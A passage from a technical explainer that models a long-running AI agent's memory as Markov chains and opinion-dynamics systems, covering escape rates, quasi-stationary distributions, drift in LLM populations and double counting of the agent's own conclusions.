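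The paper's alternative is to start with a probability distribution over possible escape rates, update it on the log, and use the whole updated distribution. It cautions that supposedly neutral starting distributions can give conflicting estimates. After 300 steps without an escape, a distribution that treats all escape rates as equally likely gives an average rate of 0.33 percent, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.17 percent. It is better to base the starting distribution on real information, such as how often other copies of the agent dropped similar notes.

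"Absorbing" is always relative to a time horizon. To be 95 percent confident that a belief has at least a 95 percent chance of lasting another *H* steps, an investigator has to show that the escape rate is below about 0.05/*H*, which takes roughly 60*H* steps without an escape. A claim about the coming week needs more than a year of logs without an escape, or about sixty copies observed for a week each, if all the copies have the same escape rate. With 300 steps and no escape, the claim is justified for about the next five steps.

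Only steps at which the agent could have revised the belief count towards *n*. If the agent rereads and rewrites its notes once an hour, 300 actions in five hours give it five chances to change its mind, and the upper bound is 45 percent per hour instead of 1 percent per action. The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the log.

### States that are only long-lived

When an agent can leave a group of beliefs but rarely does, the investigator can treat leaving as the absorbing event and calculate how long the agent stays. Suppose the server agent blames the database's settings, version or driver, choosing afresh at every step with equal probability. After blaming the driver, it has a 3 percent chance of reading the network logs and dropping all three theories instead of choosing again. On average, the agent holds each theory for about a step and a half but stays within the group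 for about 100 steps.

The figure of 100 comes from the largest eigenvalue of **Q**, where **Q** now covers the three database theories. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some row of numbers *ν* satisfies

*ν***Q** = λ*ν*

When λ is the largest eigenvalue, *ν* can be a set of probabilities. One step then keeps the proportions between the states the same and multiplies their total by λ, because a fraction 1 − λ of the probability has left. Here *ν* is one third for each theory and λ is 0.99, so the escape rate is 0.01 per step.

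This *ν* is a *quasi-stationary distribution*, meaning that a process that starts in it keeps the same distribution at every later step, as long as it hasn't left the transient states. *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for the Voter Model on Complete Bipartite Graphs* (Ben-Ari, Panzo and colleagues, 2021) summarises the theory for finite chains. If the process can get from every transient state to every other and isn't confined to a fixed cycle, there is exactly one such distribution, and the process approaches it from any transient starting state as long as it hasn't left. Once the process has this distribution, its chance of leaving is 1 − λ at each step.

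In the five-state example, λ is 0.9 and the quasi-stationary distribution is again one third for each transient state. If a thousand copies of the agent run for several weeks, about a third of those with the case still open will be undecided, a third leaning wrong and a third leaning right. These shares will hardly change from day to day, even though a tenth of the remaining copies close the case each day, two thirds of them on the wrong answer. Someone who looked only at the open cases might mistake the stable shares for a healthy balance of opinion.

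The starting state still affects how many copies last that long. A theorem in *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) corrects for this with a second set of numbers attached to the same eigenvalue. The chance that the case is still open after *n* days is approximately 1.2 × 0.9ⁿ for an agent that starts in U or R, and 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ for one that starts in W.

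These tools work best when the agent moves around inside the group much faster than it leaves. *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (2011) compares the escape rate with the spectral gap, the distance between the first and second eigenvalues, which determines how quickly the starting point stops mattering. If the gap is much smaller than the escape rate, absorption comes before the process has settled. The tools work well for the three database theories, since after one step the agent's theory no longer depends on the one it started with. The five-state chain is a borderline case. Just over half of the copies that start in W have closed the case by the fourth day. Of the rest, 62 percent are still leaning wrong, whereas the quasi-stationary distribution predicts one third. For a chain like this, it is safer to calculate **Q**ᵈ directly.

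Opinion dynamics has the same distinction between lasting and permanent states. *Breaking co-existence* (Kitching, Ramirez et al., 2025) studies models in which people copy one another's opinions. In the equations for an infinite population, two opinions can coexist forever. In a finite population without committed holdouts, agreement is absorbing, so coexistence may last a long time but eventually ends. The quasi-stationary distribution describes the mix of opinions while they coexist.

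The split between beliefs can be very uneven before absorption. Ben-Ari and colleagues analysed a network with a small group and a very large one, where people copy only members of the other group. If there is still no consensus after a long time, typically everyone agrees except a few dissenters in the large group. When the small group is a single person, there is exactly one dissenter 59 percent of the time. Similarly, the last note supporting a minority belief could remain in an agent's memory for a long time with little chance of prevailing.

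### Loops that can end in error

Some published models of AI loops give much more reassuring answers. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) models a language model that writes software and a verifier that checks mathematically whether the software meets its specification. The four stages are writing the code, compiling it, finding facts that hold on every pass through the code's loops, and proving the code correct. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and after a failure the language model tries the same stage again. Each stage therefore takes 1/δ attempts on average and all four take 4/δ, or eight attempts if δ is 0.5. As long as δ is above zero, the software is eventually verified with probability 1.

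The researchers tested the formula with 90,000 simulated trials. All of them reached verification, and the average time was close to the prediction. But the researchers generated the trials by drawing random waiting times from the same mathematical model that the formula is based on, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether the formula holds for real language models. They left tests with real language models to future work.

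Their bound on very long runs also needs a correction. They bound the chance of needing more than *k* attempts by a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ, where 1 − δ is the largest eigenvalue of **Q**. Because all four stages share that eigenvalue, the exact probability contains an extra factor that grows with *k*. For δ = 0.1, their formula gives at most about a 0.15 percent chance of needing more than 97 attempts, but the figure in their simulations was about 1 percent. A time limit based on the formula would cut off more runs than intended.

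The guarantee of eventual success depends on one assumption, that "verified" is the only absorbing state. The matrix **R** then has a single column, and every entry of **NR** is 1 whatever the other probabilities are. Suppose instead that each attempt also has a probability ε of ending the process in an error that nobody revisits. The chance of passing all four stages becomes

(δ / (δ + ε))⁴

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.68, so an error that occurs once in a hundred attempts ends almost a third of the runs. Because those runs end early, the average run length falls from 40 attempts to about 32.

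*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) treats a language model's written reasoning as a Markov chain with correct states and error states, and says that whether this treatment is adequate is an empirical question. Its example has twelve steps, each with at most a 3 percent chance of going from a correct state to an error. If the language model never recovers from an error, its chance of finishing in a correct state could be as low as 69 percent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* models runs that can end in either success or fatal failure. In an illustration based on public summaries of seven agent frameworks, it puts the chance of eventual success between 6 and 45 percent, depending on the framework. The framework with the lowest chance came within one percentage point of its final success rate after three steps.

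A verifier partly justifies the optimistic assumption, because it rejects wrong answers however confident the model is. The server agent has no such check and decides for itself when to close the case. Even with a perfect verifier, a loop can get stuck if δ falls to zero. Suppose the model fails to compile its code and writes in its notes that the compiler is broken. If it then stops trying to fix the code, every later attempt fails in the same way. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, but the loop has entered an absorbing state that the four-stage model leaves out.

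## Treating the agent's memory as a population of opinions

The calculations in the last section need a probability for every move between states. Models of opinion dynamics derive these probabilities from a simple rule for how one opinion affects another. Mathematicians and physicists developed the models to study how people influence one another, but they can also describe an agent's memory if we treat each note as a person.

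Suppose the server agent keeps 20 notes, each recording either the database or the network as the cause of the crashes. We can treat each note as an individual with an opinion. Retrieving a note then corresponds to listening to that individual, and writing a new note corresponds to adopting an opinion. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes a loop of this kind, in which an agent stores past episodes, scores them, and puts some of them back into its context when a new task arrives.

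The comparison has limits. People have different biases, which may partly cancel out, but a single model writes all the notes, so they share its bias. Retrieval also isn't random. According to *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026), systems that rank memories by past usefulness tend to keep retrieving the older ones, because these have had more time to collect good ratings. An agent also usually reads several notes at once and can write a conclusion that none of them contains. Finally, the models below describe how a memory changes when no new information enters it. A later section adds noise and fixed dissenters.

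### Copying with overwriting

Under the simplest rule, the agent retrieves one random note, writes a new note with the same conclusion, and deletes a random old note to make room. This is the Moran model from population genetics. The voter model, in which a random person copies another person's opinion, is nearly identical.

If *i* of the *N* notes blame the database, their number rises when the agent copies a database note and deletes a network note. It falls in the opposite case. Both have the same probability:

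(*i*/*N*)(1 − *i*/*N*)

At *i* = 0 and *i* = *N* the probability of a change is zero, because no opposing note is left to copy, so unanimity is absorbing. Before that, the number of database notes is as likely to rise as to fall, so their expected share stays constant. Since the share must end at 0 or 1, the chance that it ends at 1 equals the starting share. A single mistaken note among 20 therefore spreads to the whole memory 5 percent of the time, even with no evidence in its favour.

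The fundamental matrix gives the average number of updates before the memory becomes unanimous:

*T*ᵢ = *N* [ Σⱼ₌₁ⁱ (*N* − *i*)/(*N* − *j*) + Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁ᴺ⁻¹ *i*/*j* ]

A memory of 20 notes split evenly between two theories takes about 268 updates on average to lose one of them. With 40 notes it takes about 1,089, so doubling the memory roughly quadruples the time. For 20 notes, the largest eigenvalue below 1 is 0.995 and the quasi-stationary distribution is uniform, so if the memory still contains both theories after a long time, a split of 19 to 1 is exactly as likely as one of 10 to 10. A nearly unanimous memory is therefore weak evidence that the agent has been converging for a reason.

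The odds change if the agent retrieves three different notes each time and copies the conclusion that at least two of them share. If 14 of the 20 notes blame the database, that theory takes over the memory 93 percent of the time instead of 70 percent. A lone dissenting note can never spread, because the agent can't retrieve a second note that agrees with it. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), explains that chance plays almost no part in the outcome of models that favour the majority like this, while rules that favour the minority let both opinions coexist for a long time.

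Notes can also record degrees of confidence. *The incremental voter model* (Cao and Gong, 2026) analyses opinions on a scale from −*k* to *k*, where a listener moves up or down by one step and is more likely to move up the higher the speaker's opinion is. Cao and Gong prove that a finite population always ends with everyone at the same extreme. This holds even if everyone starts at zero, because a neutral speaker still moves the listener one way or the other. If an agent revised its notes by this rule, notes that all began as undecided would end up fully confident in the same direction.

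So far the agent has copied both theories equally readily. Suppose instead that its odds of writing a database note are always *r* times what they would be under plain copying. Starting from an even split, the chance that the database theory takes over is

1 / (1 + *r*^(−*N*/2))

With *r* = 1.1, a bias too small to notice in any single note, this is 72 percent for 20 notes and over 99.9 percent for 200, because a larger memory reduces the effect of chance but not of the bias.

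*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) derives a similar crossover for populations of language models and tests it with a naming game, in which agents repeatedly propose labels for the same object and no label is correct. When 8 copies of GPT-4o chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winning label varied from run to run, but with 800 copies "Cat" won consistently. Tanaka's model also covers listeners who move only part of the way towards each message. Smaller steps reduce the effect of chance and make a given bias more decisive. Tanaka doesn't claim that a population updating this way is ever absorbed, since a credence can keep approaching 1 without reaching it.

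### Memories that only grow

Many agents add notes without deleting any. If such an agent copies a random note and keeps the original, its memory follows a Pólya urn, a model in which someone draws a random ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour. If the memory starts with at least one note of each kind, it can never become unanimous, so no state is absorbing.

The shares still settle at values that depend mostly on the first few draws. When the memory holds *n* notes, a new one changes the share by less than 1/*n*, so the share moves less and less as notes accumulate. If the agent starts with one note for each theory, the final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a one in five chance that more than 90 percent of the notes end up supporting the same theory.

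A memory with 90 notes for the database and 10 for the network needs 80 more network notes to reach parity. If half of the agent's new notes copy old ones and the other half report new evidence for the network, parity takes about 225 new notes on average. With 900 notes against 100, it takes 800 even if every new note supports the network. This isn't an absorbing state, but new evidence may still be unable to change the belief before the deployment ends.

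Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, built agents whose beliefs freeze in the same way unless they forget. The system stores each belief outside the language model as two tallies, one for each side of a question. One language model puts the speaker's belief into words, and another reads the words and returns a number *e* between 0 and 1 for how strongly they support the claim. Without forgetting, the listener's credence *b* then becomes

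*b*′ = (1 − η)*b* + η*e*, with η = 1/*n*

where *n* is the total of the two tallies after the message. For an agent with a starting total of 1, the first message moves the credence halfway towards *e*, and the hundredth moves it only 1 percent of the way. To prevent this, Akbar and colleagues discount all earlier messages by 30 percent at each update. The total then levels off at about 4.3, and every new message keeps a weight of about 0.23. But the starting tally doesn't fade, so the belief is always pulled back towards the agent's initial opinion.

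### Averaging

The DeGroot model replaces copying with averaging. Applied to a memory, it means that the agent rewrites the credence in each note as a weighted average of the credences in the notes it has just read:

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)

The weights *A*ᵢⱼ are never negative, and for each note they sum to 1. If every note influences every other, directly or through a chain, and at least one gives some weight to its own previous value, all the notes converge to the same credence. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, give the two quantities that describe this process. The destination is an average of the starting credences, weighted by how central each note is. The time in which disagreement halves is

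*t*½ = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, in absolute value.

Suppose one note records a credence of 0.9 in the database theory and another records 0.6. At each rewrite, the first takes 10 percent of its new value from the second, and the second takes 20 percent from the first. The first note therefore has twice the influence of the second, and both approach 0.8. Here λ₂ is 0.7, so the disagreement halves about every two rewrites. Once the notes agree, averaging never changes them, so every shared credence from 0 to 1 is an absorbing state, but outside evidence can still move them. If the notes agree at 0.8 and new evidence leads the agent to rewrite the second as 0, both then settle at about 0.53.

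The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds a permanent anchor, usually the starting opinion:

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = λ Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*) + (1 − λ) *x*ᵢ(0)

Here λ is the agent's openness to influence, not an eigenvalue. Whenever it is below 1, the opinions converge to a single set of fixed values, which may differ from one another. For the server agent, the anchor could be a line in its standing instructions that identifies the database as the problem. The agent rereads this line in every cycle. Suppose the line implies a credence of 0.9 and gets 50 percent of the weight, while the agent's current credence gets 40 percent and the latest evidence 10 percent. If all later evidence points to a credence of 0, the agent's credence falls to 0.75 and stays there. Deleting its other notes would make no lasting difference, because the anchor would pull the credence back to 0.75.

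In bounded-confidence models, people ignore opinions too far from their own. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) calls the cut-off a "confidence radius". In the Hegselmann-Krause version, with radius *r*,

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = the average of all *x*ⱼ(*t*) with |*x*ⱼ(*t*) − *x*ᵢ(*t*)| ≤ *r*

This process always settles after a finite number of steps, either in a single cluster or in several that are more than *r* apart and no longer affect each other. Under this rule, weak contrary evidence can change a belief even when stronger contrary evidence would not. Suppose the server agent's notes put the database theory at 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, and *r* is 0.3. A new analysis that puts it at 0.2 has no effect, and the old notes settle at 0.85. An analysis that puts it at 0.6 would instead pull them down to about 0.79.

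### How language models depart from these rules

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of copying from memory. In their naming game, each of 24 agents remembered the last 20 labels it had heard. A speaker read its memory and output one of three meaningless five-letter labels, and a listener stored that label in place of its oldest one. The models they fitted output the majority label more often than its share of the memory, whereas plain copying would match that share. This bias was stronger in larger models. The behavior is closer to the majority rule than to the voter model, so a belief with a modest lead in a strong model's memory is likely to extend that lead.

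The effect also determined whose label spread. When Minegishi and colleagues mixed strong, medium and weak models from the same family and filled each model's memory with its own label, the strongest model's label won most often in all seven families they tested. When two models had equal numbers of agents, the larger model's label won 81 percent of the time for Claude and 67 percent for GPT-5. Accuracy can't explain these results because the labels had no meaning.

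Language models also break the copying rule in stranger ways. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) had a model decide whether to accept a word proposed by another agent. The model sometimes rejected a word already on its list and sometimes discarded the whole list for a word it had never held. If an agent treated its notes this way, one new entry could displace a long record.

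DeGroot's averaging model does no better. Yazici and colleagues ran discussions among 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on topics such as Bitcoin and veganism. They assigned each agent a starting stance, told it how much weight to give its own previous view, and had a separate model score every message. The agents usually came to agree, and in the Bitcoin discussions their disagreement shrank exponentially, as DeGroot predicts. But their final opinions had little to do with their starting ones. When the researchers sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, DeGroot's forecast was right 32 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Agents tended to turn against Bitcoin even when most started in favour of it, and they tended to turn in favour of veganism.

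Dhayalkar looked for the cause in single exchanges. He gave eight models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, a starting credence in a claim and then another participant's credence, and recorded the revised answer. He took 73,080 measurements, covering 45 claims, seven starting credences, seven peer credences and four wordings, plus controls without a peer. An average must lie between the numbers that go into it, but 22 to 68 percent of the updates, depending on the model, fell outside that range. Some of this movement also occurred without a peer message, but after allowing for it, 4 to 38 percent still fell outside. In 5 to 24 percent of the exchanges where the two views were far apart, the model moved away from the peer. Bounded confidence can't account for either result, since it only changes which opinions go into the average.

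The more important departure for a long-running agent is *update bias*, or drift: the average amount by which an exchange raises or lowers credence when pure averaging would leave the mean unchanged. If the drift is a constant *b* per round, a population with mean credence *m*(0) reaches

*m*(*T*) = min(1, *m*(0) + *Tb*)

after *T* rounds. At 0.02 per round, it goes from 0.3 to certainty in 35 rounds. Dhayalkar measured the drift separately for true claims and common myths, then used the measured updates to simulate populations of 10,000 agents:

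| Model | Drift on true claims | Drift on false claims | Simulated populations typically believe the false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.229 | +0.248 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.100 | +0.096 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.003 | −0.070 | no |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.069 | −0.025 | yes, in 83% of runs |
| Gemma-3 4B | +0.102 | −0.015 | yes, in 88% of runs |
| Gemma-2 9B | +0.107 | −0.040 | no |
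| Llama-3.1 8B | +0.187 | −0.088 | no |
| Mistral 7B | +0.050 | −0.084 | no |

The two smallest models' credence rises about equally on true and false claims, so they are agreeing with whatever claim is under discussion instead of evaluating it. Populations of these models end at the same mean credence whether they start at 0.3 or 0.7. Llama's credence rises on true claims and falls on false ones, as it should for a model with relevant knowledge.

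Qwen 7B and Gemma-3 4B are harder to explain, because their populations come to believe false claims even though their average drift on such claims is slightly negative. The simulations used only two of the fifteen myths (that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that people use 10 percent of their brains), and drift also varies with the current credence. Drift can therefore be positive on a particular claim even when the average is slightly negative. As in the simulations, small groups of real agents came to believe the false claims. Twelve copies of Qwen 7B finished with an average credence of 0.73 in them, and twelve of Gemma-3 4B with 0.79.

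Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, propose that each agent has an internal belief that keeps pulling on its stated one:

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *x*ᵢ(*t*) + α Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ(*t*) − *x*ᵢ(*t*)) + βᵢ(*b*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ(*t*))

The sum covers the agents whose answers agent *i* reads, and α is the strength of their influence. The hidden anchor *b*ᵢ, with strength βᵢ, need not equal the starting opinion, so a group can become more confident than any member was at the start. In one experiment, groups of three agents diagnosed diseases from symptoms over five rounds of revision. With Llama-3.1-70B, at least one agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the group's highest starting value in 77 percent of runs. In one run it went from 0.60 to 0.93.

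The anchors are more speculative. When the hidden-anchor model was fitted to some runs and tested on others, it explained 44 percent of the variation in Llama's step-by-step changes, against about 5 percent for DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen. For Qwen3-32B it did no better than those two, and for gpt-oss-20b much worse. Pokharel and Dantu say that their positive result rests on one model and that they inferred the anchor from outputs without finding it inside the model. Llama's final diagnosis was right only 43 percent of the time, the lowest of the three, so the groups were unreliable even though confidence in the right answer rose in some runs.

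Agents' beliefs can drift even when a fixed formula outside the language model updates them. Akbar and colleagues set their agents to be highly open to persuasion, started them at a mean credence of 0.50 on an invented policy question, and let them talk until they agreed. Groups using GPT-5.4 agreed on 0.50, those using GPT-5.4-mini on 0.44, those using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 0.15, and those using Llama 4 Scout on 0.01. Because the formula was fixed, the shift must have come from putting beliefs into words and reading them back. For all four models, the credence that the reader recovered correlated with the speaker's at 0.94 or higher, so this process can look accurate and still carry a bias that accumulates. An agent that writes notes and rereads them also puts its beliefs into words and reads them back in every cycle.

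### Speed and destination

Yazici and colleagues found that the network connecting the agents determined how fast they converged. This is compatible with Dhayalkar's *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, which examined what agents converged on. In the Gemini discussions run by Yazici and colleagues, the time disagreement took to halve closely followed the formula based on λ₂. In Dhayalkar's simulations, the network's connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in final credence. In his groups of twelve real agents, changing the network moved the final credence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

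A small extension of DeGroot produces both effects. Suppose every agent gives a small weight *d* to the same anchor *b*, which comes from the model they share, and averages as before with the remaining weight. Written for all agents at once, the result after *t* rounds is

**x**(*t*) − *b***1** = (1 − *d*)ᵗ **A**ᵗ (**x**(0) − *b***1**)

The weights **A** determine how quickly the agents come to agree with each other, but they all end at *b* whatever **A** is. With λ₂ = 0.7 and *d* = 0.05, disagreement halves in under two rounds, while the distance to *b* takes about 13.5 rounds to halve. The group therefore agrees quickly on something close to its starting average, then moves slowly together towards *b*, the model's own view. In a memory, changing how notes refer to one another may delay a wrong conclusion without preventing it.

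Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, found the same division in a much larger naming game, with 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents whose behaviour they took from four language models. Some populations took up to twelve times as long to agree on the sparsest network as when everyone could interact with everyone. But in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. Its populations settled on "she" over "he" when everyone could interact, but usually on "he" on the sparsest network.

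These experiments don't show how large the drift is in today's strongest models. Dhayalkar's largest model has 9 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and the four models Passaro and colleagues used in their simulations are much weaker than the best current models. Larger models didn't always drift less in Dhayalkar's sample, where Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model came to believe the myths and its 3-billion-parameter model didn't. All of these studies also concern separate agents talking to each other, and nobody has yet directly tested whether the results apply to one agent's notes.

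### Measuring the drift before blaming the memory

If the server agent's notes all blame the database, one theory may have taken over the memory by chance, or the model may drift to that theory from almost any set of notes. Deleting the notes helps in the first case, but in the second the agent will probably write them again. An investigator should therefore estimate the model's own drift before looking for a fault in the memory.

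Dhayalkar's control without a peer message is an easy first test. The investigator gives a fresh copy of the model a starting credence in the claim, asks it to reconsider without any new information, and records how far its credence moves. This is worth repeating from several starting credences and with the exact claim in question, because the average shift across other claims can have the wrong sign. To check whether credences drift when they are written in notes and read back, the investigator can have one copy write a note expressing a credence of 0.6, have another copy read it and state a credence, and see whether the answers are consistently higher or lower than 0.6.

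A more direct test runs the whole loop from a balanced memory. The investigator gives each of 20 copies of the agent ten notes for each theory, matched in length and wording, and withholds new evidence until each copy settles. Without drift, each theory should win about half the time, and a split of 15 to 5 or wider would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. The test misses weak biases. With the 10 percent tilt in the earlier copying example, the favoured theory would win 15 or more runs only about half the time, so an even result doesn't rule out drift in a larger memory.

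Comparing existing copies can hint at the source of a belief without any new runs. The thirteen copies of Eko, the island agent, disagreed about jumping and stacking, which suggests that each copy's history mattered more than a common drift. If all thirteen had adopted the same mistaken view, the model would have been the first thing to suspect.

The model may have learned in training that databases cause most crashes of this kind, which may well be true, so drift towards the database theory isn't necessarily an error. The investigator can separate useful background knowledge from blind agreement by repeating the balanced test on a copy of the system with a planted network fault, this time letting the agent read the logs. If most copies of the agent still settle on the database, the drift is strong enough to override the evidence, and cleaning up the notes won't fix it.

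## Checking whether the agent counts its own conclusions as evidence

Twelve notes blaming the database are strong evidence if the server agent wrote them about twelve separate crashes. But if eleven of them summarise the first, together they are worth about as much as one note, and an agent that counts all twelve will be much too confident. This mistake is usually called double counting. Engineers who combine readings from several sensors have long guarded against it, and Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, point out that language models face the same problem when they draw on an agent's memory.

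Double counting can happen even when the model favours neither theory, so the balanced test in the last section can miss it. An agent can read every log correctly and still reach a point where new logs hardly change its beliefs.

### The lock-in model

Qiu and colleagues modelled this for groups of people and AI systems. In their model, *N* agents estimate an unknown number μ, and at every step each agent takes its own noisy measurement of it. Each agent has two beliefs. Its private belief has mean *μ̂*, the average of its own measurements, and precision *p*, which is 1 divided by the variance and grows with every measurement. Its aggregate belief, with mean *ν̂* and precision *q*, also includes what other agents report:

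**q**(*t*+1) = **p**(*t*+1) + **W** **q**(*t*)

**ν̂**(*t*+1) ⊙ **q**(*t*+1) = **μ̂**(*t*+1) ⊙ **p**(*t*+1) + **W**(**ν̂**(*t*) ⊙ **q**(*t*))

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists agent by agent. Each entry *w*ᵢⱼ of the trust matrix **W** is the weight that agent *i* gives to the aggregate belief agent *j* reports. At 0, agent *i* ignores the report, and at 1 it accepts the stated precision in full. The double counting happens in the last term of each equation, where agent *i* adds agent *j*'s report as if it were new, even though the report may already contain what agent *i* told agent *j* earlier.

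If the spectral radius of **W** (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1, every agent's estimate converges to the truth with probability 1. If the spectral radius is above 1, at least one agent has zero probability of converging to the truth. Its estimate settles on a false value while its stated precision grows exponentially.

This claim is about the aggregate belief, *ν̂*, which the proof in the appendix uses to define the error. The theorem as printed has *μ̂* instead, which can't be right, because the average of an agent's own measurements converges to the truth whatever other agents report. The clause that every agent goes wrong if the spectral radius is above 1 and **W** is invertible also needs correcting. Two agents that ignore each other and reread their own reports with weights of 1.1 and 0.5 meet both conditions, but the agent with the weight of 0.5 converges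 to the truth.

The main application involves one AI adviser and *N* − 1 people who talk only to it. If the adviser gives weight *a* to each person's belief and each person gives weight *b* to the adviser's belief, the group converges on a false value when (*N* − 1)*ab* is above 1. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough. In simulations, estimates approached the truth when (*N* − 1)*ab* was 0.9 and settled on a false value in all 15 runs when it was 1.1.

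Qiu and colleagues then replaced the equations with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, held opinions on each of four topics from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy played an expert authority but took its views from the group. After many rounds of consultation, opinions on every topic gathered near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9.

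The instructions may explain part of this result, because they described the authority as having expertise and required the agents to take an unambiguous stance, which discourages moderate opinions. A shared drift of the kind Dhayalkar measured could also produce this pattern. The topics have no agreed right answer and no new evidence arrived during the runs, so the simulation shows that opinions converged but not whether evidence could have changed them afterwards.

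The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 840,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. If models learn from users and users learn from models, the variety of users' messages should fall faster after each model update. On the main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, the trend turned downward at all three updates with data. But variety fell overall among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among individual heavy users, all six versions of the analysis showed a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The variety of concepts in people's messages is also only a rough proxy for the variety of their beliefs.

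### One agent rereading its own summary

The paper concerns people and models together, but its equations also cover a single agent if **W** has just one entry, *w*. Suppose the server agent is measuring how much memory the database leaks per hour. Each day it takes a new measurement and averages all the measurements in its log. It then combines this average with yesterday's summary, which it treats as an independent report with weight *w*. If one measurement has a precision of 1, the precision the agent claims on day *t* is

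*q*ₜ = *t* + *w* *q*ₜ₋₁

The summary came from the same log, so the agent counts old measurements again every day. By day *t*, the measurement from day *k* has a total weight of

1 + *w* + *w*² + … + *w*ᵗ⁻ᵏ = (*w*ᵗ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (*w* − 1)

The *k*th measurement's share of the estimate is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If *w* is above 1, this share approaches (*w* − 1)/*w*ᵏ rather than zero as measurements accumulate. With *w* = 1.1, the first measurement's share never falls below 0.1/1.1, or 1/11.

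The variance of a weighted average is the variance of one measurement times the sum of the squared shares. Here that sum approaches (*w* − 1)/(*w* + 1), which is 0.1/2.1, or 1/21. However long the agent continues, its estimate is therefore only as accurate as a plain average of 21 measurements. Its stated precision meanwhile grows by about 10 percent a day without limit. After 100 days, the results for different weights are:

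| Weight *w* | Measurements implied by stated precision | Measurements its accuracy is worth | Share of the first measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 198 | almost 100 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 5,050 | 75 | 2.0% |
| 1.1 | about 1.5 million | 21 | 9.1% |

With *w* = 0.5, the agent counts almost twice as much evidence as it has, but each measurement's share still shrinks towards zero and the estimate converges to the truth. With *w* = 1, the estimate also converges, but the agent is far too confident in it.

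The difference matters most when the early evidence is bad. Suppose a faulty sensor reads 10 megabytes too high for the first 50 days and then works perfectly. If *w* = 1.1, all the later measurements together never get more than 1.1⁻⁵⁰, or 0.9 percent, of the weight in the agent's estimate, so the estimate stays at least 9.9 megabytes too high on average. If *w* = 0.5, the average error falls below 1 megabyte about 450 days after the sensor starts working.

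An agent can reread its own summary without making a mistake, but the right weight for the summary depends on what else the agent reads. If the agent deletes its raw log and adds each new measurement once to yesterday's summary, then *q*ₜ = 1 + *w* *q*ₜ₋₁, and the right weight is 1. A weight of 1.1 leads to the same permanent share of 1/11, while a weight of 0.5 makes the agent forget so quickly that its accuracy never exceeds that of three measurements.

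Copies of a summary can push its total weight above 1. If the same summary appears in the agent's knowledge file and in its task list, and the agent gives each copy a weight of 0.55, the total is 1.1. Summarising can also make a claim look more certain than it was. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes memory systems that rewrite a hedged remark as a flat assertion and lose its source, so the agent can no longer judge how much weight to give the claim.

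Storing conclusions with probabilities attached doesn't prevent double counting either. *Belief Memory* combines evidence with the noisy-OR rule, whose standard form treats every item of evidence as independent. Under that form, an item that alone supports a credence of 0.3 raises it to 0.97 if the agent counts it ten times.

### When a wrong belief makes the next update worse

In the lock-in model, the agent's measurements stay accurate whatever it believes. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, study agents whose beliefs also affect which questions they ask and how well they interpret the answers. They measure how far an agent is from the truth with a potential:

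Ψ(*b*) = −log *b*(*s*\*)

Here *b*(*s*\*) is the agent's credence in the true answer *s*\*, and the logarithm is natural. A credence of 1 gives a potential of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.05 gives about 3.

The argument compares the agent's update with what Bayes' rule would do from the same belief. Let *c*(*b*) be the average amount by which the agent's update leaves the potential higher. The key assumption is that this error grows at least in proportion to how wrong the agent already is:

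*c*(*b*) ≥ *m*Ψ(*b*) − *c*₀ whenever Ψ(*b*) ≥ *U*₀

where *m*, *c*₀ and *U*₀ are constants and *m* is positive. One answer can help a perfect reasoner only so much, and the proof caps this average benefit at Ψ₁\* + *B*. The first term is a perfect reasoner's potential at the start, and *B* allows for differences in beliefs and questions. This leads to a threshold:

*U* = the larger of *U*₀ and (Ψ₁\* + *B* + *c*₀)/*m*

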